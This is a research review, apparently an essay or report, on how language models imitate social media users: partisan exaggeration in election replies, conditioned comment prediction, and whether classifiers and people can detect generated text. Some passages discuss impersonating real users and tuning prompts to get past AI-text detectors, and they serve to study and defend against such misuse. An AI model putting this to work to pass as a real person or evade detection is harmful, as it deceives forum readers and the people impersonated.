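Readers would be right 50% of the time by guessing, so these success rates overstate how often they recognised the human conversation. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise it, a success rate of 61% means that they recognised it 22% of the time. The same calculation gives 32% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama 3.

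GPT-4o is more closely related to the model in the election experiment, so "indistinguishable" is probably too strong for those comments. Readers on a real forum would probably catch fewer generated comments, though, because nobody shows them the human version alongside or warns them that one of the two is fake. Regular members of r/The_Donald might do better than paid participants because they know the forum's slang and jokes. The generated conversations also date from December 2024, and newer models may be more convincing.

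Passing as a human is also easier than passing as Anna. The participants judged whether a conversation looked human, without a particular user in mind. Anna's friends on the forum could compare the text with what they know of her, but neither experiment tested readers like them.

### How text can fool a reader and not a classifier

A classifier can add up many differences that are each too small to notice. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", made up 26.4% of the words in real r/The_Donald comments and 23.5% in those GPT-4 generated from real histories. In a 40-word comment, that is 10.6 function words against 9.4. If each word were an independent draw, the count would have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the gap is only 0.4 standard deviations and no reader could use this clue. Over 14 such comments, the totals are 148 and 132 with a standard deviation of about 10, so the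 gap grows to 1.6 standard deviations.

A classifier can combine this difference with hundreds of others. The classifier did just as well in r/HillaryClinton, where the shares of function words were almost equal (26.6% and 26.3%), so it must have relied on something else there. Cirulli and colleagues found that real and generated text differed more in two- and three-word phrases than in single words.

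People don't seem to add up clues in this way. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* saw between one and sixteen comments, and did not clearly improve overall with longer conversations. They did best at eight comments and fell back to roughly chance at sixteen, perhaps because they got tired. The 58 most successful participants mostly mentioned style, such as overly formal language. Several complained that the generated comments were too long. The researchers had matched the word counts, so the comments may have seemed long because they said less in the same number of words.

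### Whether a history makes the text harder to detect

Pagan and colleagues tested whether generated replies passed for the users' own by adding information about the user one step at a time and training a classifier to tell single generated replies from real ones. With only a written profile in the prompt, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. The profile made little difference compared with giving no information about the user, and sometimes made detection easier. Adding ten of the user's past replies cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made replies harder to detect for some models and easier for others.

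They also had each model write twenty replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. This usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but the classifiers still did clearly better than chance. The replies that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the users had written.

Sounding human and sounding like a particular person turn out to be different achievements. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models a summary of a text and asked them to write it in the author's style, with either no examples of that author's writing or five. They used one program to guess the author and another, GPTZero, to detect AI text. For Reddit posts, the results were:

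| | No examples | Five examples | The author's real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right author among the program's top five of 100, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Right author among the program's top five of 100, GPT-4o | 19% | 27% | 90% |
| Judged human by GPTZero, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 21% | 100% |
| Judged human by GPTZero, GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% |

Examples helped, but the output was still far from the users' own writing. Going from two examples to ten made little further difference, so a longer history may not bring the style much closer to theirs. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models, which would explain GPT-4o's very low scores.

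Their follow-up tests, averaged over three models, distinguish more clearly between passing as human and matching the target author. Choosing examples of about the same length as the target raised the share of Reddit texts that GPTZero judged human from 11% to 52%, but left the author-guessing score at about 35%. Choosing examples on the same topic halved that score, to 17%, while slightly raising the share judged human. An impersonator who tuned the prompt to evade a detector could easily produce text that passes as human but doesn't sound like the target.

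Newer models also struggled. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked them to write another on a different kind of product. They picked 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. A generated review counted as a success if its embedding was as close to those of the examples as the embeddings of two reviews by the same person normally are to each other.

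Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, including one that told it not to copy, its output contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched the examples. The reviewers' own texts had only 58 such matches with each other. Copying might still be good enough for a fraudster, and Gupta and Ishihara warn that text that fails a machine test can easily deceive a person.

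### Why a detector may fail elsewhere

Cirulli and colleagues suggest that embeddings could help to detect bots. But they trained and tested a separate classifier for each forum, and don't report testing either one on the other forum. Every generated comment also came from GPT-4. A t-SNE map of both forums shows the real comments overlapping, away from all the generated ones. This is encouraging, but subject to the usual weaknesses of t-SNE maps.

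A detector trained only on GPT-4 text would probably have more trouble with a different model than with a different forum, because it learns how GPT-4 differs from people, and another model may differ from them in other ways. Gupta and Ishihara found that each model has a recognisable style. Their classifier sorted reviews into six models and humans with about 87% accuracy, and it mistook Gemini 3 Pro's reviews for human ones more often than any other model's.

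*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that detectors with nearly perfect scores on their own data did much worse on new subjects and new models, because many had learned quirks of the dataset. Political forum posts may be especially poor training data. In *C-ReD* (2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text, detectors trained on opinionated writing such as film reviews often transferred less well than those trained on questions and answers.

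Trokhymovych and colleagues measured the drop in detector performance for imitated social media users. Their training data covered 17 languages, two models, and prompts with and without the user's past threads. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen generated message as more artificial than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their best detector scored 0.97 on new users from the same dataset, but 0.71 on tweets from real AI-powered bots whose own messages had revealed what they were. The existing detectors they tried scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on those tweets.

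Even a detector that works as intended would be hard to use on single comments. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of generated comments and 80% of human ones, and one comment in a hundred is generated. About 96% of the comments it flags would then be human. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages, as Trokhymovych and colleagues do, helps if the mistakes are random, but not if a real person's style looks artificial, because the detector will then mislabel nearly everything they write.

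## Imitating X users in the 2024 election: why more history produced more extreme replies

On Reddit, real histories increased GPT-4's support for the forum's candidate, and opposition almost disappeared. On X, histories made the replies more partisan for both Democrats and Republicans. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models imitated people who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election. Given a user's past tweets, most of the models matched the user's party more often, but they also took sides far more often than the user did. The researchers call this generative exaggeration, meaning that a model overstates a person's most noticeable traits.

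The exaggeration is large and appears in most of the models. The experiment provides less evidence about what causes the exaggeration, and it did not vary the amount of history.

### A leaning score against thirty tweets

From a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X about the election, the researchers picked 1,186 users who had each written at least 50 tweets. They took 3,893 real replies by these users and had six models answer the same tweets in the users' place. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), the French company Mistral (Mistral 123B and Mistral 7B) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek V2).

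A separate classifier labelled 50 of each user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), neutral (0) or pro-Democratic (−1). The average of these labels was the user's leaning score. The researchers counted users above 0.25 as Republicans, users below −0.25 as Democrats and the rest as neutral.

In one condition, the prompt gave the model this score and an explanation of the scale, but nothing else about the user. In the other, it gave the user's usernames, bio and 30 past tweets, but not the score. Both prompts included the conversation so far and asked for a reply of at most 100 characters that fitted the user's profile.

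The experiment therefore compares a label with a history. The history always contains 30 tweets, so the experiment can't show that exaggeration grows as tweets are added. The history condition also adds the user's bio, where people often announce their politics, so the tweets may not account for the whole change. The tweets all came from the election dataset, which leaves out whatever the user wrote about subjects like football or work. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a more general history might have given different results.

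### Measuring ideological consistency

The main measure compares each reply with the user's group. Let C be the group (+1 for Republicans, 0 for neutral users, −1 for Democrats) and s the stance of a reply on the same scale. The loss for that reply is

loss = |C − s| / 2

The researchers averaged the loss over all the replies for a group and subtracted the result from 1 to get the group's ideological consistency. They did this separately for the real replies and for each model's.

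Suppose a Republican writes ten replies, of which four are pro-Republican, five are neutral and one is pro-Democratic. Each pro-Republican reply has a loss of 0, each neutral reply 0.5 and the pro-Democratic reply 1. The losses add up to 3.5, so the average loss is 0.35 and the consistency is 0.65. An imitation with nine pro-Republican replies and one neutral reply has an average loss of 0.05 and a consistency of 0.95. It scores higher because it leaves out most of the real person's neutral replies. The target is therefore the human score, not 1, and a score above or below it is a distortion.

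For a Republican, the formula simplifies to (1 + average stance) / 2, so it measures the replies' average lean but not their spread. A set of replies that was 65% pro-Republican and 35% pro-Democratic would also score 0.65, even though none were neutral. For neutral users, the score can't fall below 0.5, because a partisan reply loses only 0.5. If 87% of the replies imitating a neutral user were partisan, the score would still be 0.565.

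### How the replies changed

When the prompt included only a user's leaning score, about 45% of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. When the prompt also included the user's history, that share rose to 95%, and the share of neutral replies for neutral users fell from 71% to 13%.

Part of that fall comes from the design. The score labels a user as neutral, whereas the model has to infer this from the history. Some users in the neutral group were also fairly one-sided. For example, someone whose tweets are 24% pro-Democratic and 76% neutral has a score of −0.24 and counts as neutral. Thirty of their tweets would include about seven that favour the Democrats and none that favour the Republicans, so the model could reasonably infer that they sympathise with the Democrats. Its mistake is to express that sympathy in almost every reply, when the user expresses it in about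 one tweet in four.

The supplement counts the replies by stance. These are the shares for the real users and the larger model in each family:

| | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, score only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3, history | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral 123B, score only | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral 123B, history | 61% | 13% | 26% |
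| Gemini 2.0 Flash, score only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, history | 42% | 36% | 22% |

With only the score, DeepSeek wrote many replies that didn't match the user's politics, although its overall mix looked realistic. In the history condition, it wrote 1,130 pro-Republican replies. If 95% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, those users can account for at most about 1,190 of the 3,893 replies. At the score condition's rate of 45%, they would account for at most about 535 pro-Republican replies, yet DeepSeek wrote 1,197 in that condition. It must have written more than half of them for Democrats and neutral users. A researcher who checked only the totals would have missed these errors and preferred the score condition.

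Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. But the table shows that the simulated crowd as a whole moved towards the Democrats. When given user histories, every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at least 60% pro-Democratic replies, three times the real share, while pro-Republican replies were slightly rarer than in reality. These findings could both be true, because the first is about how individual users come across and the second is about the total. The counts don't show how many of the extra pro-Democratic replies were written for neutral users and how many for Democrats who would normally have stayed neutral.

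Gemini 2.0 Flash is the main exception. It was already highly partisan with only the score, and adding the history made it slightly less so. Nudo and colleagues judge that it came closest of any model to the real users' politics in the history condition, although it still wrote twice as many pro-Democratic replies as those users did. In the score condition, Mistral matched the users' stances most closely.

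### Toxicity

The researchers scored every reply from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and counted scores above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. When given only the leaning score, all the models wrote very few toxic replies. Histories made toxic replies more common, and both Google models wrote them more often than the users did. One of those two was also the model that best matched the users' politics, so a model can exaggerate one trait without exaggerating another.

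A second measure compares a reply with the particular user's own tweets. If t is the toxicity of the generated reply and r₁ to r₃₀ are the toxicity scores of the tweets in the prompt, then

P(t) = (number of tweets with rⱼ ≤ t) / 30

A reply that is at least as toxic as 24 of the 30 tweets scores 0.8. If the generated replies were typical of the user, the scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about one reply in 31 would be more toxic than every tweet in the prompt. For nearly all the models, most replies scored above 0.5. Scores for the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were clearly skewed towards the top, and those for the Google models peaked sharply at exactly 1.

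This is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure records how a reply ranks, not how rude it is, so a mild grumble from someone who is always polite gets a 1. People may also be ruder when they answer a political tweet than they are in general, in which case their real replies would also rank above the middle. Nudo and colleagues could have checked this by calculating the same percentiles for the real replies, but they don't report doing so.

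### Hashtags, emojis and vocabulary

The generated replies exaggerate users' style even more than their politics. The table gives the percentage of pro-Democratic replies with at least one hashtag or emoji. Among real users, the figures are 4% for hashtags and 13% for emojis.

| | Hashtags, score only | Hashtags, history | Emojis, score only | Emojis, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 83% | 71% | 39% | 66% |
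| Mistral 123B | 34% | 51% | 26% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 13% | 15% | 32% |

Pro-Republican replies show the same pattern. Nudo and colleagues write that the overuse is greatest when the model has a history, but among these three models that holds consistently only for emojis. Gemini used fewer hashtags with a history than without. DeepSeek's partisan replies also contained hashtags less often with a history, but the history made more of its replies partisan, so about 65% of all its replies had a hashtag in both conditions. In the score condition, DeepSeek hadn't seen any of the user's tweets, so it can't have copied its hashtags from them. It probably relied on a general stereotype of political tweets.

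The paper also compares how often individual emojis and hashtags appear. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often, while a few, such as #oldmantrump, were slightly less common than in real tweets. DeepSeek clearly overused hashtags overall, with 2,280 in its replies against 97 in all 3,893 real ones, but the ratios for single hashtags are uncertain because each may depend on a handful of human tweets.

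Adding a user's history made the vocabulary of the generated replies more realistic, even though it made their politics less so. The researchers measured vocabulary with log(distinct words + 1) / log(total words + 1), which depends less on text length than the plain ratio used in the Reddit experiment does. In small samples, the generated replies used a wider range of words than the real ones, but they became more repetitive than the real ones as the sample grew. Adding the history brought the models closer to the human pattern.

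### Whether training explains the exaggeration

Nudo and colleagues attribute the overuse of slogans and party labels to the way models are trained. These terms are good predictors of the words around them, so, they argue, training a model to predict the next word gives them extra weight. They did not test this, and next-word training should discourage overuse, because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the words people actually wrote. A model that predicts a hashtag in 70% of replies when people use one in 4% gives too little probability to replies without one, so it would be penalised very often.

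Instruction tuning is a more plausible source. Pagan and colleagues found that the number of hashtags was an especially strong clue for detecting replies on X written by the chat versions of Llama and Mistral. But hashtags and emojis became weaker clues when the prompt included the user's past replies and relevant posts. In the election experiment, by contrast, adding histories made the overuse of emojis worse. Running that experiment on the same model before and after instruction tuning would test this explanation directly.

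*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. Tam recorded the internal activity of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A single direction in that activity separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, although the model identified the right party only 64.4% of the time when asked. Pushing the activity one way along this direction led the model to complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for insurance for every American. Pushing it the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a real congressman, apparently without any basis. Thirty partisan tweets in a prompt might give a similar push, strong enough to affect replies where the user would have stayed neutral. Tam worked with single tweets, so this is a guess, but researchers could check it by measuring how far a full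 history moves the activity and comparing that with the user's real replies.

Tam also tried removing the direction, and some completions still leaned left. The cause could be the preferences of the people who rated answers during training or the balance of views in the training text. Either might help explain the surplus of pro-Democratic replies on X.

Nudo and colleagues also suggest that prompt design did not cause the exaggeration, but their evidence is thin because they used one wording per condition. In the history prompt, they told the model that the bio reflects the user's ideology and values and should guide its replies, which encourages it to express political views. Prompt wording can matter a great deal. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) gave an uncensored model invented profiles and compared the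 toxicity of its posts with that of real Reddit comments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 1.37 when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when it allowed toxic language and 0.07 when it instructed the model to adjust its toxicity to the profile. A similar instruction in the X study, such as telling the model that the user takes a side in only half of their replies, might remove much of the exaggeration.

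The format of the leaning score may also matter. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), telling models to adopt a partisan persona was enough to polarise which messages they endorsed, while a neutral persona kept them moderate. A number such as −0.64 may be harder for a model to act on than a description. Given that score, the smaller DeepSeek model once described the task instead of writing a tweet. Some of the gap between the two conditions on X may therefore come from a weak label rather than from the history itself. However, the results aren't directly comparable, because endorsing a message is a different task from writing a reply.

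### Why X and Reddit gave different results

The Reddit and X experiments agree on one point: real histories made the generated text more partisan. They disagree about opposition. Histories hostile to the candidate rarely produced hostile comments on Reddit, while on X the models readily took the side of Democrats and Republicans. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

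| | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 2016 | 2024 |
| Models | GPT-4 | Six from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek |
| History compared with | No history | A leaning score |
| Contents of the history | All the user's comments in the forum in 2015 | Usernames, bio and 30 tweets |
| Conversation | A forum for one candidate's supporters | Political tweets |
| Length limit | None in the prompt | 100 characters |
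| Stance towards | The forum's candidate | Either party |

The most important difference is probably who else is in the conversation. An opponent of Trump in r/The_Donald has to contradict nearly everyone in the thread, while a Democrat on X may well be replying to another Democrat. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that models mainly follow the conversation they are in, so they strengthen views among like-minded people and soften disagreements between opponents. If that is right, the exaggeration on X should be strongest when users reply to their own side, but Nudo and colleagues don't separate those replies from replies to opponents.

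One example shows both tendencies in a single reply. The original tweet scolds people who refuse to vote for Biden, and the real user replied that voting for him would lead to people losing their rights. Gemma 3, imitating this user, first agreed with the tweet ("Exactly!") and then called Biden a menace. On Reddit, the tendency to agree may have been stronger because the thread was long and one-sided. On X, 30 tweets about the election may have been enough to outweigh it.

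Differences in how stance was labelled could also account for some of the difference. On Reddit, the labels covered only views of one candidate, so an attack on Clinton in r/The_Donald might count as neutral about Trump. On X, they covered support for either party. The X classifier was meant to label a message neutral unless it explicitly supported a side, so it would miss sarcasm from real users more often than slogans from a model. This would make the users look more neutral than they were and widen the gap between them and the imitations. But hashtags alone can't explain the effect of histories, because DeepSeek used them about equally often in both conditions.

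The 100-character limit doesn't explain why histories increased partisanship on X, because it was the same in both conditions there. It could have made replies on X blunter than comments on Reddit, since it leaves little room for qualifications and over a quarter of the real replies were longer. But DeepSeek often exceeded the limit, and a quarter of its replies in the history condition had at least 116 characters.

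Running the same models on both sets of conversations, with the same baseline and stance classifier, would be the simplest way to settle the question. Cirulli and colleagues didn't use any of the six models from the X experiment, and Nudo and colleagues didn't use GPT-4. Other research is also divided. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* based its simulated users on real data and found that they drifted towards neutral positions. These users were interacting with one another, so neutral replies may have encouraged more neutral replies. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, note the conflicting findings and advise researchers to compare a simulation with real data before relying on it.

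### Newer models

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues published their paper in *Online Social Networks and Media* in January 2026, with the same conclusions in the abstract. No one seems to have directly replicated the study on newer models.

The closest experiment is in *PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 5,862 real users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. Each model received a detailed profile of the user and the five past actions that best matched the words of the current thread, then continued the thread. The researchers compared the shares of supportive, opposing and neutral comments with those in the real continuations. They added up the differences between the three pairs of shares, giving a score from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

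| | Distance from the real stances |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.452 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.649 |

Halving each figure gives the share of comments whose stance would have to change to match reality, about 9% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Applying the same formula to the totals from the X experiment gives 0.87 for DeepSeek V3 with histories, 0.82 for Mistral 123B and 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This comparison is rough because the data and task differ, but GPT-5.4 at least seems much closer to real users than most of the 2025 models were.

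The distances don't show whether a model was too partisan or too neutral. Every model was given both a profile and a history, so the experiment also can't show whether the history helped or hurt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than most of those in the table, on real users' behaviour. Its distance was 0.155, slightly better than GPT-5.4's, which suggests that training on what people do can correct much of the distortion, whatever its direction.

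## Predicting a user's next comment: post history against written profile

The experiment on X checked whether imitations took the same side as the real user. Schwager and colleagues set a harder test, which they call conditioned comment prediction. A model wrote each user's last reply without seeing the original, and they measured how close the two texts were. An untuned model did much better with a user's history than with a written profile, but that advantage nearly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the model on other people's replies. The untuned model apparently learned mostly the form of a social media reply from the history, and much less that was specific to the user.

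### How the test works

The researchers collected 7.79 million English tweets, mostly from the accounts that 100 politically active users followed, and 3.38 million German tweets about politics. For Luxembourgish, they used 1.02 million comments under articles on the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. They kept only direct replies to someone else's post or to an article, and dropped users with fewer than four. They kept up to 30 replies from each remaining user, so the model was given 3 to 29 earlier exchanges before predicting the last reply. In each language, they fine-tuned on 3,800 users and tested on 650 others.

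The prompts took four forms. The first contained only the post to reply to. The second added a profile of the user's background, language, worldview and behaviour, which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had written from the user's earlier comments. The third replaced the profile with the earlier comments themselves and what each was replying to, laid out as if the model had written the comments earlier in the same chat. The fourth included both the profile and the history.

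The three measures that matter most here are embedding distance, BLEU and length ratio. Embedding distance is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the generated reply and the real one, so lower is better. For example, when a tweet attacked the makers of Skittles, the real user replied that they had never liked Skittles and now knew why. The fine-tuned model wrote almost the same thing, at a distance of 0.08. When another tweet complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user sympathised, but the fine-tuned model told the author to be grateful for having a job, at a distance of 0.58. BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases between the generated reply and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Length ratio is the length of the generated replies divided by that of the real ones, so the ideal is 1.

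These are the English results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged over five runs:

| In the prompt | Distance, untuned | Distance, fine-tuned | BLEU, untuned | BLEU, fine-tuned | Length ratio, untuned | Length ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.615 | 0.418 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 4.42 | 1.00 |
| Profile | 0.513 | 0.407 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 4.91 | 0.94 |
| History | 0.428 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
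| Profile and history | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Without a history, the untuned model wrote replies more than four times as long as the real ones. The profile made them slightly longer but brought their meaning closer to that of the real replies, so it must have contained useful information about the user or the user's usual subjects. The history corrected the length and brought the meaning closer still.

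After fine-tuning, the model given no information about the user scored 0.418, marginally better than the untuned model given both a profile and a history. Before fine-tuning, adding a history reduced the distance by 0.187. After fine-tuning, it reduced the distance by only 0.019 and barely changed BLEU.

The baseline makes the history look more valuable than it is. The instruction was to comment on the content, without mentioning X or asking for a short reply. The post-only prompt also included an instruction to stay consistent with the model's previous writing style, although it contained no previous writing. Adding a sentence that asked for a brief, informal reply might have produced much of the same improvement as the history.

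It would be wrong to conclude that exactly a tenth of a history's value is personal. Fine-tuning teaches more than form, because the model also learns what people in this crowd usually say about this sort of tweet. And nobody knows how low the distance could go. A person who answered the same tweet twice would not write the same words, so even a perfect imitation would have a distance above zero. Call that floor f. The history then closes

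(0.418 − 0.399) / (0.418 − f)

of the gap that remains after fine-tuning. That is 6% if f is 0.10 but half if f is 0.38. Asking people to reply to the same posts again some weeks later would give an estimate of f.

### Another user's history as the control

Comparing a history with an empty prompt can't separate form from person, because a history supplies both. Giving the model a stranger's history would help to separate them. The stranger's replies are just as short and informal as the user's but reveal nothing about the user. If the untuned model's distance with a stranger's history is s, its gain splits into two parts:

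0.615 − 0.428 = (0.615 − s) + (s − 0.428)

The first part is what anyone's history would provide, and the second is what this user's history adds. If the second part were 0.019, as it was after fine-tuning, s would be about 0.447. Schwager and colleagues make a related point when they advise researchers who lack a user's real history to put generic example replies in the prompt. But they did not test a stranger's history, so s is unknown.

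A randomly chosen stranger may also write about different subjects, which could mislead the model. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this problem on a simpler task, sorting news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
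| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The model scored 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's. That gap overstates the benefit of personal information, because most of it arose from the wrong history lowering the score. A model trained to work without histories scored only 2.3 points lower than the model given the right one. When the researchers replaced the articles with their category labels, the gap between the right and wrong user was still 8.7 points, so subject matter accounts for most of it.

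For users absent from training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. This is the closest parallel to the test on X, where no test user appeared in training. But sorting articles depends heavily on subject and leaves no room for personal style, so a person's own history may well matter more for writing comments.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, found that a larger share of the benefit depended on the records being the user's own, across six tasks that included writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. The user's own records made each token of the correct answer about 4% more probable on average. Records from other users, matched on content and length, made it about 2.4% more probable, and using a stranger's entire set of records made it only 0.5% more probable. On these figures, close to 60%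 of the benefit came from seeing relevant examples of the task, regardless of who wrote them.

For comment prediction, the best control would be the post history of someone else who replies to the same kind of posts from the same political side. If that history worked as well as the user's own, the model would only be imitating the group the user belongs to.

### How much history helps

Untuned Llama needed about five exchanges of history before its replies settled in length and meaning. The fine-tuned version wrote replies of about the right length with no history. Schwager and colleagues found that its BLEU score and word overlap with the real reply kept rising up to 29 exchanges, without levelling off.

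However, the number of test users varies with history length, so the curve partly compares different people. Someone with 29 past replies probably posts a lot, and frequent posters may repeat themselves more, which would make them easier to predict. Cutting the same users' histories to 5, 10 and 20 exchanges would remove this doubt.

Other tests did find a limit to how much history helps. Zhang and colleagues, who simulated users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, got the best results from the five past actions most relevant to the thread, and adding more made their models worse. Liu and colleagues also found that five records worked best. With ten records instead of five, the share of cases where the records did more harm than good rose from 23% to 32%. In *APeB* (2026), a test of how well models predict people's choices of products and media, extending the history from 60 to 240 records did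 not improve results.

These results are compatible with the rising curve on X. When a program picks the most relevant records first, each further record is less relevant than the one before. Schwager's model, however, received a user's replies without this selection. Zhang's models also had a detailed profile built from the user's earlier behaviour, so extra posts probably had less to add.

An impersonator might not need a long history. Schwager and colleagues note with concern that their fine-tuned models already performed well with five to ten exchanges.

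### When the form improves and the meaning gets worse

The fine-tuning that helped in English did much less in German and backfired in Luxembourgish. These results come from Llama with both a profile and a history:

| | BLEU, untuned | BLEU, fine-tuned | Length ratio, untuned | Length ratio, fine-tuned | Distance, untuned | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 | 0.083 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
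| German | 0.065 | 0.095 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.579 | 0.605 |

The other two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, showed the same pattern in Luxembourgish. Before fine-tuning, Ministral's replies were three times too long. Fine-tuning brought them close to the right length but moved their meaning further from the real replies. The decline also appeared with an embedding model made for Luxembourgish, so it is unlikely to be caused by the main embedding model handling the language poorly.

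Schwager and colleagues think that models this small understand Luxembourgish too poorly to learn more than its surface features. Training on all three languages together did not help. Their explanation is plausible, but the Luxembourgish data also differ because users were commenting on whole news articles, and a short comment on a long article could be about almost anything in it. The untuned models' longer replies may have scored better because they mentioned more of the article.

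Whatever the cause, the Luxembourgish imitations looked more like comments after fine-tuning but had less to do with what the users meant. A researcher who measured only length and shared phrases would have concluded that fine-tuning had improved them.

Model size made little difference in English. The fine-tuned Qwen3 models had from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), but their distances ranged only from 0.421 to 0.408. The smallest matched untuned Llama-3.1-8B.

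### The Next Reply Prediction dataset

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, provides 1,000 cases in English and 1,000 in German for this kind of comparison. Each case has three earlier exchanges, a new tweet, the user's real reply, and two replies by Qwen3-8B, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

The researchers compared the three sets of replies on features such as sentence complexity, parts of speech, topic and emotion. The fine-tuned replies were closer to the human ones on every group of features. The untuned model used more conjunctions, covered more topics and sounded more positive than the users did. The researchers also sorted embeddings of the replies into clusters and measured how similar each model's replies were to the human ones. In German, the similarity was 0.80 for the untuned model and 0.97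 for the fine-tuned model. In English, it was 0.90 and 0.96.

To calculate these scores, the researchers averaged each feature over all the replies in a set and then compared the sets. Shuffling the generated replies among the 1,000 users would leave the averages unchanged, so a score of 0.97 is possible even if every generated reply sounds like the wrong person. The dataset pairs each generated reply with the real one, so it can support a stricter test.

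They also trained a classifier to sort replies into human, untuned and fine-tuned. With its best combination of features, its F1 score in English was 0.80 for untuned replies, 0.64 for fine-tuned ones and 0.65 for human ones. The untuned model's style was evidently still recognisable with three exchanges in the prompt. Fine-tuning made replies harder to identify, but the classifier still did much better than guessing, which would score about 0.33.

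### Training on beliefs and emotions: HumanLM

Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the words of a reply, but people can express the same opinion in many ways. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead tried to train a model on six aspects of the state of mind behind a user's reply: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style.

During training, the model reads a written profile of the user and a post, then writes short statements about one of the six aspects, such as that the user disagrees with the policy or feels for the victims. A second model, GPT-5 mini, scores each of several such attempts for consistency with the user's real response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model also writes full responses, which GPT-5 mini scores in a similar way. At test time, the model reasons about the user's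 state before it writes the response.

Scoring the aspects separately gives the model clearer feedback. Suppose the real user felt sorry for the victims of a fire and blamed the government. An attempt that sympathises with the victims but praises the government might get the same overall score as one that blames the government but mocks the victims. The overall scores alone wouldn't show which half of each attempt was right.

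The researchers tested the method on 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. The responses include book reviews, Reddit advice, political blogs, chats with AI assistants, work emails and comments on news videos. A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how well the main points of each generated response matched those of the real one.

HumanLM beat the best alternative by 16.3%, the average of six relative gains that ranged from 4.3% on chats to 36% on book reviews. The absolute scores are very low, and the simulated users still miss most of what the real people said. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, against 10.4 for the strongest single alternative and 9.5 for the untuned Qwen3-8B on which it was built.

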